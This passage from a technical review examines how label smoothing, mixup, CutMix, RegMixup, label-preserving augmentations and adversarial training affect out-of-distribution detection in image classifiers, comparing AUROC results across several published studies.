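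The label-smoothing gradient comes only from training images. The logits of an OOD image change only because the weights it passes through change, and the mathematics doesn't determine by how much. If OOD logits shrank by the same fraction as ID logits, the max-logit AUROC would not change, and if they shrank by more, detection would improve.

The argument therefore depends on Xiong and colleagues' measurement that, on ImageNet-200, smoothing shrinks max logits by a larger fraction for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. The finite gap may explain this difference, since one-hot training produces the largest logits for ID inputs and limiting the gap would reduce those logits the most. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment here tests it directly.

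### How the damage depends on the amount of smoothing

Label smoothing was known to harm detection well before the v2 recipe. In *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, Lee and Cheon (2020) trained a WRN-40-2, a 40-layer residual network with double the usual width, for 150 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They used a range of values of $\alpha$ and tested on handwritten digits, clothing, scenes and other unfamiliar images. Smoothing lowered AUROC at every value, and more smoothing lowered it further. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, AUROC fell steeply once $\alpha$ passed the value that gave the best calibration.

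Lee and Cheon explain this by comparing smoothing with outlier exposure, a method that adds unfamiliar images to the training set and trains the network to give them uniform probabilities. Its loss has two parts:

$$H(y, p_{\text{ID}}) + \lambda\, H(u, p_{\text{OOD}})$$

Here $H$ is cross-entropy, $u$ is the uniform distribution over classes and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part. The label-smoothing loss splits in a similar way:

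$$(1-\alpha)\,H(y, p_{\text{ID}}) + \alpha\, H(u, p_{\text{ID}})$$

Label smoothing applies the uniform target to ID images. On one reading, this trains the network to treat familiar images partly as outliers, which removes some of the contrast that a detector needs. A second reading draws on knowledge distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. On this reading, smoothing is equivalent to learning from a teacher that gives uniform probabilities for every training image.

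The outlier reading implies that detection should get steadily worse as $\alpha$ grows. A sweep by Xiong and colleagues on ImageNet-200, with a ResNet-18 and the max-logit score, only partly agrees. The gap column comes from the formula above, for 200 classes:

| $\alpha$ | Logit gap at the minimum | Average AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 87.01 | 86.37 |
| 0.10 | 7.5 | 84.00 | 86.87 |
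| 0.25 | 6.4 | 84.54 | 86.45 |
| 0.50 | 5.3 | 84.72 | 86.51 |
| 0.95 | 2.4 | 81.30 | 75.30 |

Xiong and colleagues write that larger values of $\alpha$ cause larger drops in AUROC. Their numbers support this only at the ends of the range. AUROC falls by three points when $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 0.1, then rises by 0.7 points between 0.1 and 0.5, which is small enough to be noise between training runs. It drops further at 0.95, but accuracy also falls by 11 points, so that network is a worse classifier overall.

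The size of the gap therefore doesn't predict how much detection worsens on this dataset. A gap of 5.3 is no worse for detection than one of 7.5. If the outlier reading were the whole explanation, a network at $\alpha = 0.95$, whose target for the correct class is only 0.055, should be nearly useless as a detector, but its AUROC is still 81%.

The two sweeps differ in architecture, number of classes, training length and OOD sets, so either pattern could be the exception. In both, the usual setting of 0.1 already harms detection. Lee and Cheon's sweep went as low as 0.001 and AUROC fell there too, so even very light smoothing does not clearly avoid the harm.

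### Effects on other scores

Like the full v2 recipe, smoothing affects some scores far more than others. On ImageNet-200 with $\alpha = 0.1$, Xiong and colleagues report these average AUROCs:

| Score | Without smoothing | With smoothing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 87.49 | 85.41 | −2.08 |
| Max-logit | 87.01 | 84.00 | −3.01 |
| ViM | 86.98 | 83.31 | −3.67 |
| Energy | 86.68 | 82.15 | −4.53 |
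| NNGuide | 87.83 | 71.48 | −16.35 |

GEN loses the least, and NNGuide goes from best to worst by a wide margin. Smoothing alone reproduces much of the difference between v1 and v2 networks, including NNGuide's drop.

That table leaves out the MSP, but Xu and colleagues tested it. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 they trained on six randomly chosen classes and used the other four as the unfamiliar ones. They also ran a CIFAR-100 test with four known classes from CIFAR-10 and ten unknown ones from CIFAR-100, and a test on Tiny ImageNet. They report a false positive rate for each score, and lower is better:

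| Test | MSP, no smoothing | MSP, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Max-logit, no smoothing | Max-logit, $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.2 | 9.1 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| SVHN | 29.1 | 20.4 | 19.1 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 54.7 | 54.9 | 41.1 | 53.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.4 | 32.7 | 11.5 | 32.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 77.6 | 77.3 | 75.7 | 77.1 |
| Average | 38.8 | 38.9 | 30.0 | 38.7 |

Label smoothing made the MSP worse on MNIST and CIFAR-100 and better on SVHN, but did not change its average. It made the max logit worse on all five tests, eliminating its average lead of almost nine points over the MSP.

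The smoothed target offers an explanation, because the loss is lowest when all the incorrect logits are equal. If that held for every input, and the logits averaged zero, the largest logit would determine all the others and therefore the MSP, so the two scores would rank inputs identically. Real networks only approach this state, but the near-identical columns for smoothed networks suggest that they get close. Smoothing removes most of the extra information that one-hot training leaves in the absolute size of the logits, which the max logit would otherwise capture.

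Evidence about failure prediction does not automatically carry over to detecting unfamiliar inputs. Xia and colleagues found that smoothing consistently made the MSP worse at separating right from wrong predictions. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, smoothing did not, on average, make the MSP worse at separating known from unknown classes. It also improved one score, GradNorm, which is based on the size of a gradient. GradNorm's average false positive rate fell from 43.5, the worst of the eight scores without smoothing, to 38.5, about level with the others.

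### Tighter clusters and the KNN score

Smoothing also makes the features of training images from the same class cluster more tightly in the last hidden layer, as Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*. With smoothed labels, every image of a class has the same best set of logits, up to a constant. The logits are a linear function of the features, so training moves all the images of a class towards similar features. With one-hot labels, no finite set of logits is best, and training can move the features of some images much further than others.

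Tight clusters ought to help a detector that measures distance to the training data. Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* and found that smoothing improves KNN detection. They measured the distance from each input to its single nearest training example in several layers of the network, including the logits, then put the distances on a common scale and averaged them.

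Smoothing shortened the distances for both ID and OOD inputs, but it shortened the ID distances more. Xiong and colleagues measured the same imbalance in the logits. The extra shrinkage moves an ID input's large max logit towards those of OOD inputs, but it moves the input's small distance to the training data further below theirs. Suppose an ID input lies 2.2 from its nearest neighbour and an OOD input lies 2.0 from its own, so the detector ranks them in the wrong order. If the distances shrink by 40% and 20% respectively, they become 1.32 and 1.6, and the detector ranks the pair correctly.

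Bahri and colleagues also prove that if ID points contract towards the centre of the training data faster than OOD points contract towards its edge, the ratio of OOD distance to ID distance grows. The proof assumes this unequal contraction, as the ranking proposition does, and the evidence for it comes from measured distances.

Smoothing at $\alpha = 0.1$ raised the AUROC in 26 of 31 pairings of a training set with an unfamiliar set. The AUROC rose from 72.2% to 85.5% for a network trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, and from 96.9% to 99.7% for one trained on clothing images and tested on handwritten digits. The drops were mostly small, and the largest two, of 1.6 and 2.0 points, were on letter-like or digit-like images for which the AUROC was already above 95%. More smoothing improved detection up to a point that varied with the dataset, then worsened it.

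The KNN results from Xiong and colleagues do not repeat this gain. Each pair of numbers is the near-OOD AUROC followed by the far-OOD AUROC:

| ID dataset | Max-logit, no smoothing | Max-logit, smoothing | KNN, no smoothing | KNN, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.52 / 91.10 | 82.13 / 86.05 | 90.64 / 92.96 | 90.03 / 93.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.05 / 79.67 | 80.35 / 78.44 | 80.18 / 82.40 | 78.84 / 81.24 |
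| ImageNet-200 | 82.90 / 91.11 | 80.74 / 87.25 | 81.59 / 91.49 | 81.37 / 91.14 |

KNN gets slightly worse in five of the six comparisons and improves by 0.16 points in the other. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 it loses far less than the max logit, which supports the view that most of the damage is in the logits. On CIFAR-100, KNN loses 1.3 points on average and the max logit only 1.0, which doesn't fit that view, though both changes are small.

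The two studies used very different networks. Bahri and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, for ten epochs on the colour images, and a three-layer fully connected network on the digits and clothing. Smoothing raised their CIFAR-10 network's KNN AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 57.3% to 59.8%. The ResNet-18 in the later study averages about 90% on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. A well-trained residual network may already form clusters so tight that smoothing adds little.

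The scores also differ, since Bahri and colleagues used raw distances, while the KNN score of Sun and colleagues first scales every feature vector to length one. If smoothing shortens the feature vectors of ID inputs, that would affect raw distances but not scaled ones. Averaging over several layers is a less likely cause, because Bahri and colleagues also scored single layers. For a network trained on celebrity faces and tested on CIFAR-10, the result from the last hidden layer alone improved from 71.7% to 76.0% with smoothing.

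Neither study changes the network and the distance separately, so the reason they disagree is still unknown. The later figures are the better guide for a modern residual network, and in them smoothing leaves KNN detection roughly as good as it was. On CIFAR-10, smoothing makes the choice of score matter more, because it raises the near-OOD FPR95 from 61% to 94% for the max logit but only from 34% to 37% for KNN.

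## Mixup and CutMix

Unlike label smoothing, mixup and CutMix change the image as well as the label. They combine two training images into one and give the result a label in the same proportions. Mixup blends the images pixel by pixel:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_A + (1-\lambda)x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)y_B$$

CutMix pastes a rectangle of one image into the other. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, write it as

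$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1-M) \odot x_B$$

with the same formula for the label. $M$ is a grid of ones and zeros, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The zeros form a rectangle with $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ of the image's width and height, so the pasted patch covers a share $1-\lambda$ of the area.

Suppose $x_A$ is a photograph of a dog, $x_B$ is a photograph of a cat, and $\lambda = 0.75$. With mixup, a pixel with brightness 200 in the dog photograph and 40 in the cat photograph becomes 160, and the result looks like a dog with a faint cat laid over it. If the photographs are 32 by 32 pixels, CutMix replaces a 16-by-16 square of the dog photograph with part of the cat photograph. In both cases the label is 0.75 dog and 0.25 cat.

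Training draws $\lambda$ from a Beta distribution whose single parameter sets the mixing strength. Papers usually call this parameter $\alpha$, but here it is $s$ because $\alpha$ already stands for the amount of label smoothing. On average, the less prominent image contributes 10% of the mixture at $s = 0.2$, 25% at $s = 1$ and 41% at $s = 10$.

For the dog–cat image, the loss is lowest when the dog logit exceeds the cat logit by $\ln(0.75/0.25)$, about 1.1. With label smoothing, the best gap is finite and the same for every image, but with mixing it depends on $\lambda$ and grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches 1. A network that could infer $\lambda$ exactly from an image would still be fully confident about unmixed images. Detection suffers only if the low confidence on mixed images carries over to unmixed ID images.

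### Conflicting early results

Two tests from 2019 gave conflicting results for mixup. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, trained VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They used $s = 0.4$ and the MSP. Mixup raised the AUROC from 80.6% to 83.3% on ImageNet photographs of classes outside the training set, and from 73.3% to 95.9% on Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the training images. They caution that they used only two datasets and one architecture.

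Yun and colleagues trained PyramidNet-200, a much deeper network, on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs and also used the MSP. Their seven unfamiliar sets were five sets of photographs and two kinds of random noise. They included Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image and leaves the label unchanged. The AUROCs for photographs and noise below are averages of their results for each set:

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, five photograph sets | AUROC, two noise sets | AUROC, all seven |
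|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 83.6 | 86.2 | 90.0 | 87.3 |
| Mixup | 84.2–84.4 | 64.1 | 12.1 | 49.3 |
| Cutout | 83.5 | 84.2 | 30.0 | 68.7 |
| CutMix | 85.5 | 92.3 | 99.8 | 94.4 |

The accuracy range for mixup covers $s = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, and the paper does not specify which setting the detection test used. Mixup slightly improved classification accuracy at both settings, but detection failed. On uniform noise, the detector's AUROC was 0.8%, meaning it scored almost every noise image as more familiar than almost every real photograph.

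The noise sets have a large effect on the averages. Without them, Cutout lowers AUROC by 2 points instead of 19, Mixup still lowers it by 22, and CutMix still raises it by 6.

In *RegMixup*, Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) explicitly dispute the favourable result for mixup. They trained a wide residual network (WRN-28-10) and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with five random seeds, and tested each classifier on three unfamiliar sets. Mixup at $s = 0.3$ improved accuracy for all four pairings of network and dataset but lowered AUROC in 11 of the 12 detection tests. The largest drop, from 96.0% to 87.5%, was for the wide network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. On ImageNet-1K, mixup at $s = 0.1$ made little difference. AUROC was 55.5% with mixup and 56.0% without it, on an unfamiliar set so hard that both networks were close to guessing.

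Their appendix repeats the CIFAR tests with CutMix, and the advantage that Yun and colleagues found does not reliably appear. CutMix beat plain training in six of the 12 tests and did worse in the other six. Its effect ranged from a gain of 5.5 points to a loss of 10.2.

### Mixing strength on ImageNet-200

A later experiment varied the strength directly. Xiong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-200 with each method at three strengths and measured the max-logit AUROC, averaged over the near-OOD and far-OOD groups. Plain training gives an AUROC of 87.0% and an accuracy of 86.4%:

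| Strength $s$ | Mixup: AUROC | Mixup: accuracy | CutMix: AUROC | CutMix: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 86.48 | 87.11 | 83.93 | 86.68 |
| 1 | 84.70 | 86.27 | 82.45 | 86.30 |
| 10 | 81.82 | 82.04 | 81.58 | 85.89 |

Both methods lower AUROC at every strength, and heavier mixing lowers it further. At $s = 10$, mixup also lowers accuracy by more than four points, so part of its AUROC loss may reflect a worse classifier. CutMix lowers AUROC about as much at that strength, with almost no loss of accuracy. At $s = 0.2$, CutMix slightly raises accuracy but lowers AUROC by three points.

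The same value of $s$ gives mixup and CutMix essentially the same distribution of labels, so the difference between them at $s = 0.2$ must come from how they combine the images. One possible reason is that a CutMix patch taken from a cat photo may contain only background. The label still gives the cat its share, so the network is trained to be unsure even though no cat is visible in the image. In *AlignMixup*, Venkataramanan, Kijak and colleagues (2021) raise a related concern, that randomly chosen patches can mislead a classifier into learning uninformative features. Their method aligns corresponding parts of two images inside the network before blending them, and they report better OOD detection than with earlier mixing methods.

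A comparison with label smoothing supports the same conclusion. On average, mixup at $s = 0.2$ moves about a tenth of the label's weight away from the main class, as label smoothing does at $\alpha = 0.1$. But on ImageNet-200, mixup lowers the max logit's detection performance only about a sixth as much. A mixed image contains evidence of how uncertain its label should be, while label smoothing assigns uncertain labels even to ordinary photographs. This difference would explain why mixup does so much less harm, though no experiment here isolates it.

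### Max-logit and KNN results on CIFAR

On CIFAR, Xiong and colleagues tested the v2 recipe's combination of mixup (at $s = 0.2$) and CutMix (at $s = 1$). The AUROCs are near-OOD before the slash and far-OOD after it:

| ID dataset | Training | Accuracy | Max-logit | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 95.06 | 87.52 / 91.10 | 90.64 / 92.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixup and CutMix | 95.95 | 84.39 / 88.89 | 91.58 / 94.33 |
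| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 77.25 | 81.05 / 79.67 | 80.18 / 82.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixup and CutMix | 79.69 | 77.57 / 72.68 | 78.99 / 83.08 |

On CIFAR-10, mixing makes the max logit a worse detector but slightly improves KNN, which uses the features from which the logits are computed. On CIFAR-100, mixing raises accuracy by 2.4 points but lowers the max logit's far-OOD AUROC by 7, while KNN changes by about a point in either direction. On ImageNet-200, KNN loses about a point, so mixing can harm the features too.

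Scores that use the logits also differ in how much detection performance they lose. On ImageNet-200, the same combination of mixup and CutMix reduces performance by 1.4 points for GEN, 1.9 for the max logit, 2.6 for energy and 9.4 for NNGuide. The drops rank in the same order with label smoothing.

Pinto and colleagues also found that mixup's results depended on the score. For most methods they used a score that ranks inputs exactly as the energy score does, but it worsened mixup's results, so for mixup they used the entropy of the softmax probabilities instead. Where mixup did worse in their 12 tests, it did so even with the score that suited it better. Choosing a score by its detection results makes every method look somewhat better than it would in practice, because nobody could make that choice for truly unknown inputs.

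### Mixed images as stand-ins for OOD inputs

An image that is half dog and half cat belongs to no single class, so it is a little like an OOD input. Xiong and colleagues tested this resemblance by computing the max-logit AUROC between ID and mixed images and between mixed and OOD images. As the second image's share rises towards one half, mixed images become easier to separate from ID images and harder to separate from OOD images. By this score, heavily mixed images are reasonable stand-ins for OOD inputs.

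Outlier exposure uses uncertain labels only for outliers, whereas in standard mixup every training image is a mixture. The network therefore learns to give uncertain outputs for images in general, which lowers the scores of ID images towards those of mixed images. If OOD images already score like mixed images, this makes ID and OOD images harder to tell apart.

Pinto and colleagues measured how mixup affects the entropy of the softmax output, which is low when the softmax puts nearly all its probability on one class. They blended 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes, each in 20 proportions. A network with plain training had low entropy at every proportion, even on half-and-half blends. Training with mixup raised the entropy at almost every proportion, including those close to an unmixed image.

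They attribute this to mixup-trained networks practically never training on an unmixed image, since a random $\lambda$ is almost never exactly 0 or 1. But at the $s = 0.3$ they used on CIFAR, about 28% of mixtures are at least 99% one photograph and have an almost one-hot label, so a lack of clean images can't be the whole reason for the network's high entropy.

Xiong and colleagues report that adding mixup lowers the AUROC between mixed and OOD images, and conclude that ID and mixed images have become less separable. That doesn't follow, because the lower AUROC would only mean that mixed images are closer to OOD ones. They even count the same change as an advantage when their revised version of mixup produces it. They may have meant the AUROC between ID and mixed images. The unequal shrinkage of ID and OOD max logits is better evidence, because it is directly relevant to detection and doesn't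 rely on mixed images as stand-ins.

### RegMixup

If the trouble is that mixing makes the network unsure about ordinary images, an obvious remedy is to keep ordinary images in training. Pinto and colleagues do this in RegMixup, which adds the mixup loss to the usual one instead of replacing it:

$$L = H(y, p) + \eta\, H(\tilde{y}, \tilde{p})$$

Here $H$ is cross-entropy, $p$ is the softmax output for an unmixed image and $\tilde{p}$ is the output for a mixed one. They found that $\eta = 1$ works well and that results do not depend much on the value of $\eta$. Training takes about 1.5 times as long as plain training, compared with 1.2 times for mixup.

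The clean term also changes which mixing strength works best. Without it, heavy mixing gives a network training images that look nothing like its test images, and in the RegMixup experiments a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy fell from 77.1% at $s = 0.1$ to 72.2% at $s = 10$. When the clean term was included, the most accurate networks used $s = 10$ or $s = 20$. At those strengths most mixtures are close to half and half, so they resemble OOD inputs, and their labels are split almost evenly between two classes. A RegMixup network's predictions had very low entropy on nearly unmixed images and high entropy on all other mixtures.

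RegMixup beat plain training in all 12 CIFAR tests and also gave the most accurate single networks. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, it raised AUROC by only 0.1 to 0.2 points when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, but by 6 to 10 points when they were house numbers.

Xiong and colleagues got smaller gains with a ResNet-18 and the max logit. The first AUROC is again near-OOD and the second far-OOD:

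| ID dataset | Plain | Mixup and CutMix | RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.52 / 91.10 | 84.39 / 88.89 | 89.19 / 93.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.05 / 79.67 | 77.57 / 72.68 | 82.22 / 82.40 |
| ImageNet-200 | 82.90 / 91.11 | 81.48 / 88.70 | 82.85 / 91.10 |

On ImageNet-200, RegMixup matches plain training on detection and raises accuracy from 86.4% to 87.6%. With the MSP instead of the max logit, RegMixup detects about half a point worse than plain training on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 to 1.3 points better on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K.

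The tie on ImageNet-200 holds only at $s = 10$. Averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD sets, RegMixup's max-logit AUROC rises from 81.5% at $s = 0.2$ to 82.1% at $s = 1$ and 87.0% at $s = 10$, the reverse of the trend for plain mixup. The stand-in account explains part of this. The network can be unsure about a heavy mixture and confident about a clean photograph because the two look different, but a light mixture looks almost the same as a clean photograph, so the network has difficulty telling them apart.

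A shortage of clean images does not explain why RegMixup at $s = 0.2$ does five points worse than mixup at the same strength without the clean term, because adding them should not make detection worse. The RegMixup runs may have included CutMix, as most of the paper's "mixup" results do, but CutMix alone reaches 83.9% at that strength. These results therefore support using RegMixup's heavy mixing along with its loss. Tuning for accuracy would have led to the same choice here, since RegMixup was also most accurate at $s = 10$.

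### What could explain the conflicts

The two 2019 studies both used softmax confidence, so the choice of score cannot explain why they disagree about mixup. Mixing strength alone cannot explain the conflicting results either, because Thulasidasan and colleagues saw a benefit at $s = 0.4$, while Pinto and colleagues saw harm with lighter mixing, at $s = 0.3$. Strength could still account for some of the 22-point loss on photographs that Yun and colleagues found, if they used $s = 1$.

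For CutMix, the choice of score is a more plausible cause of the conflicting results. CutMix helped when Yun and colleagues used the MSP and hurt when Xiong and colleagues used the max logit, which degrades more than the MSP under the full v2 recipe. But none of these studies scored the same CutMix network both ways on the same test sets. The effect also depends on the network. When Pinto and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 classifiers against Tiny ImageNet, CutMix raised the AUROC by 5.3 points for the wide residual network and lowered it by 0.4 points for the ResNet-50.

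The evidence that mixup helps detect unfamiliar classes is a gain of 2.7 points for one network on one dataset. Several networks and datasets show harm, with repeated runs in the two later studies, so harm is the safer expectation for mixup without a clean term. The results on Gaussian noise are harder to reconcile, since mixup raised the AUROC by 23 points in one 2019 study and lowered it by 67 in the other. The studies used different networks, training images and possibly mixup strengths, and no experiment varies these one at a time.

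## Image changes that leave the label alone

Mixup and CutMix change the image and the label together, so their results can't show which change does the damage. Many other augmentations change only the image. A photograph of a dog may come out darker, tilted or partly covered, but its label stays 100% dog. Seven of these augmentations appear in the tests below:

- Random erasing blanks out a randomly placed rectangle.
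- RandAugment applies several randomly chosen transformations in a row, such as rotations and colour changes, at a strength that the engineer sets in advance.
- TrivialAugment applies a single transformation at a random strength, so it has nothing to tune.
- AugMix runs copies of the image through short chains of transformations and blends the results with the original. The published version also adds a loss term that rewards similar predictions for the original and the altered copies.
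- Style augmentation repaints the image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which keeps the shapes but replaces the textures.
- DeepAugment passes the image through an image-to-image network with randomly distorted weights.
- PixMix combines the image with fractals and other patterned pictures that belong to no class.

Because the label stays one-hot, training keeps pushing the correct logit up however much the image is altered, without the finite target that label smoothing sets. Image changes should therefore change the size of the logits little, as long as the network can still learn to classify the altered images. Random erasing and TrivialAugment leave the size roughly unchanged on ImageNet-200.

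### Results in OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues tested five of these augmentations with the MSP and with ASH, a post-hoc method that sets the smaller activations in the feature vector to zero, rescales the rest and then computes the energy score. AUROCs are near-OOD before the slash and far-OOD after it:

| Training | ImageNet-200 accuracy | MSP | ASH | ImageNet-1K accuracy | MSP | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
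| Plain | 86.37 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 82.38 / 93.90 | 76.18 | 76.02 / 85.23 | 78.17 / 95.74 |
| Style augmentation | 83.41 | 80.99 / 88.44 | 80.65 / 93.70 | 74.68 | 75.78 / 85.73 | 78.21 / 94.90 |
| RandAugment | 86.58 | 83.17 / 90.34 | 81.56 / 94.53 | 76.90 | 76.60 / 85.27 | 79.81 / 95.01 |
| AugMix | 87.01 | 83.49 / 90.68 | 82.87 / 94.66 | 77.63 | 77.49 / 86.67 | 82.16 / 96.05 |
| DeepAugment | 85.00 | 81.39 / 88.79 | 80.61 / 93.84 | 76.77 | 76.67 / 86.26 | 79.14 / 93.90 |
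| PixMix | 85.79 | 82.15 / 90.23 | 81.36 / 95.01 | 77.44 | 76.86 / 85.63 | 78.92 / 92.17 |

On ImageNet-1K's near-OOD sets, AugMix raises the MSP's AUROC by 1.5 points and ASH's by 4.0. AugMix with ASH reached 82.16%, the highest near-OOD AUROC of any method in the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues conclude that augmentations help detection, and help more when the post-hoc method is strong.

That conclusion fits the near-OOD results on ImageNet-1K better than the rest of the table. On the ImageNet-1K far-OOD sets, four of the five augmentations lower ASH's AUROC, and PixMix lowers it by 3.6 points. The same four also lower far-OOD AUROC for ReAct, a related method that caps unusually large activations. AugMix is the only augmentation that improves the results in every column.

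With these augmentations, the MSP's detection results mostly follow accuracy. On ImageNet-200, the five augmentations rank in the same order by accuracy and by near-OOD AUROC. The three that lower accuracy (style augmentation, DeepAugment and PixMix) also lower near-OOD AUROC, by 1.2 to 2.4 points. On ImageNet-1K, only style augmentation lowers accuracy, and it is also the only one that lowers the MSP's near-OOD AUROC. Label smoothing and CutMix, by contrast, can raise accuracy while worsening detection.

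Training histories differed among the ImageNet-1K networks. Zhang and colleagues used published weights where they could and otherwise fine-tuned the plain network for 30 epochs. The plain network trained for 90 epochs, but the AugMix weights probably came from a 180-epoch run, because *One Model, Many Behaviors* lists a 180-epoch AugMix network with exactly the same accuracy. On ImageNet-200, where the default was 100 epochs, AugMix improves the MSP by only 0.15 points (near) and 0.55 points (far), though both gains exceed the standard deviations of the plain runs (0.06 and 0.09).

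Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images steer a network away from spurious features, meaning patterns that correlate with a label but aren't part of its meaning. An OOD image that happens to contain such a pattern may get a high score. The idea is reasonable, but they did not test it, and the results for style augmentation fit it poorly. Style augmentation replaces textures, which are among the most obvious spurious features in photographs, yet it had the worst near-OOD MSP results on both benchmarks.

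The benefits are clearer when the ID test set also includes altered images. Zhang and colleagues ran a second ImageNet-1K test in which the detector should also accept blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs, drawings and other renditions of the training classes, and newly collected ordinary photographs. The plain network's near-OOD AUROC with the MSP falls from 76.0% to 60.8%, because many of these images get low scores. All five augmentations recover some of the loss, ranging from 0.6 points for RandAugment to 2.7 for DeepAugment. AugMix raises the AUROC of SHE, a score that compares an input's features with stored training patterns, from 61.2% to 69.7%. One would expect such a gain, since a network trained on distorted dogs should be less likely to give a blurred dog a low score. Far-OOD results are mixed even in this test, and RandAugment lowers SHE's AUROC from 83.0% to 76.7%.

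### TrivialAugment on CIFAR and ImageNet-200

The 2025 experiments by Xiong and colleagues added random erasing and TrivialAugment to plain training on the CIFAR datasets, which Zhang and colleagues' augmentation results do not cover:

| ID dataset | Training | Accuracy | Max-logit | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 95.06 | 87.52 / 91.10 | 90.64 / 92.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random erasing | 95.36 | 88.47 / 91.99 | 91.30 / 93.96 |
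| CIFAR-10 | TrivialAugment | 95.51 | 92.15 / 95.28 | 92.32 / 95.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 77.25 | 81.05 / 79.67 | 80.18 / 82.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random erasing | 76.91 | 80.96 / 82.31 | 79.91 / 83.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | TrivialAugment | 78.78 | 81.92 / 82.91 | 79.98 / 85.53 |

On CIFAR-10, TrivialAugment raises the max-logit AUROC by more than four points on both the near-OOD and far-OOD sets. It also cuts FPR95 from 61.3% to 32.4% on the near-OOD sets and from 41.7% to 19.7% on the far-OOD sets. Accuracy rises by less than half a point, so better accuracy can't explain much of the improvement.

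The gains on CIFAR-100 are smaller, occur mostly on far-OOD sets, and depend on the baseline. Xiong and colleagues' plain runs reached a far-OOD AUROC of 80.75%, about a point above the published baseline in the table, which reduces TrivialAugment's gain from 3.2 points to 2.2. On ImageNet-200, TrivialAugment barely changes the results for max-logit and other scores. Even the fragile NNGuide loses only 1.2 points with TrivialAugment and 1.4 with random erasing, compared with 16 with label smoothing.

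A shortage of training images doesn't explain why the same augmentation helps a lot on one dataset and not at all on another. CIFAR-100 has 500 images per class, ImageNet-200 has about 1,300 and CIFAR-10 has 5,000. If the shortage were the reason, CIFAR-100 would gain the most, but CIFAR-10 does.

Another possible reason ImageNet-200 gains nothing is that ordinary ImageNet training already varies its images a good deal. It crops a random region of each photograph and resizes it to a fixed size, so the same object appears at many scales. CIFAR training usually just shifts the picture by a few pixels and flips it, which leaves TrivialAugment more to add. This doesn't explain why CIFAR-10 gains more than CIFAR-100.

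TrivialAugment also removes a weakness of the plain CIFAR-10 network, whose features separate near-OOD images better than its logits do. In the plain network, KNN reaches an AUROC of 90.6% and the max logit reaches 87.5%. With TrivialAugment, the two scores are level. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, the max logit already beats KNN on near-OOD sets before any augmentation, so TrivialAugment may have less to improve there. The far-OOD results are harder to compare this way because the published figures differ. The plain KNN result on ImageNet-200 is 93.2% in Zhang and colleagues' table and 91.5% in Xiong and colleagues'.

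The large near-OOD gain on CIFAR-10 gives some support to the spurious-feature account. One of the near sets, CIFAR-100, comes from the same image collection as CIFAR-10, so the two differ in what they depict but hardly at all in colour or sharpness. A network that had only got better at noticing unusual colours would not improve much on CIFAR-100. The reason for the difference remains a guess, because no experiment here varies image size, training-set size and baseline augmentation one at a time.

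### Adversarial training

Adversarial training also changes the image and keeps the label, but it looks for the worst change instead of picking one at random. Writing $\delta$ for the change to the pixels and $\epsilon$ for its maximum size, training minimises

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \; -\log p_y(x+\delta)$$

averaged over the training images. The inner search usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps that increase the loss and shrinks the change back to the allowed size whenever it grows too large. The network then trains on the result.

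There are two common ways to measure the size of an image change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, here on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. An $\ell_2$ change of 5, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, alters each value by about 3 levels out of 255, which a person would barely notice.

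*One Model, Many Behaviors* includes 14 adversarially trained ResNet-50s and one network from the same series with $\epsilon = 0$, which is ordinary training. The AUROCs are averages over its 21 detection methods and eight OOD sets, so they don't describe softmax scores alone:

| Norm | $\epsilon$ | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.90 | 88.90 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.01 | 75.69 | 88.50 |
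| $\ell_2$ | 0.03 | 75.88 | 88.37 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.05 | 75.58 | 88.86 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.1 | 74.86 | 88.53 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.25 | 74.15 | 87.90 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.5 | 73.22 | 87.50 |
| $\ell_2$ | 1 | 70.50 | 85.99 |
| $\ell_2$ | 3 | 62.86 | 79.85 |
| $\ell_2$ | 5 | 56.15 | 74.45 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.5 | 73.75 | 87.25 |
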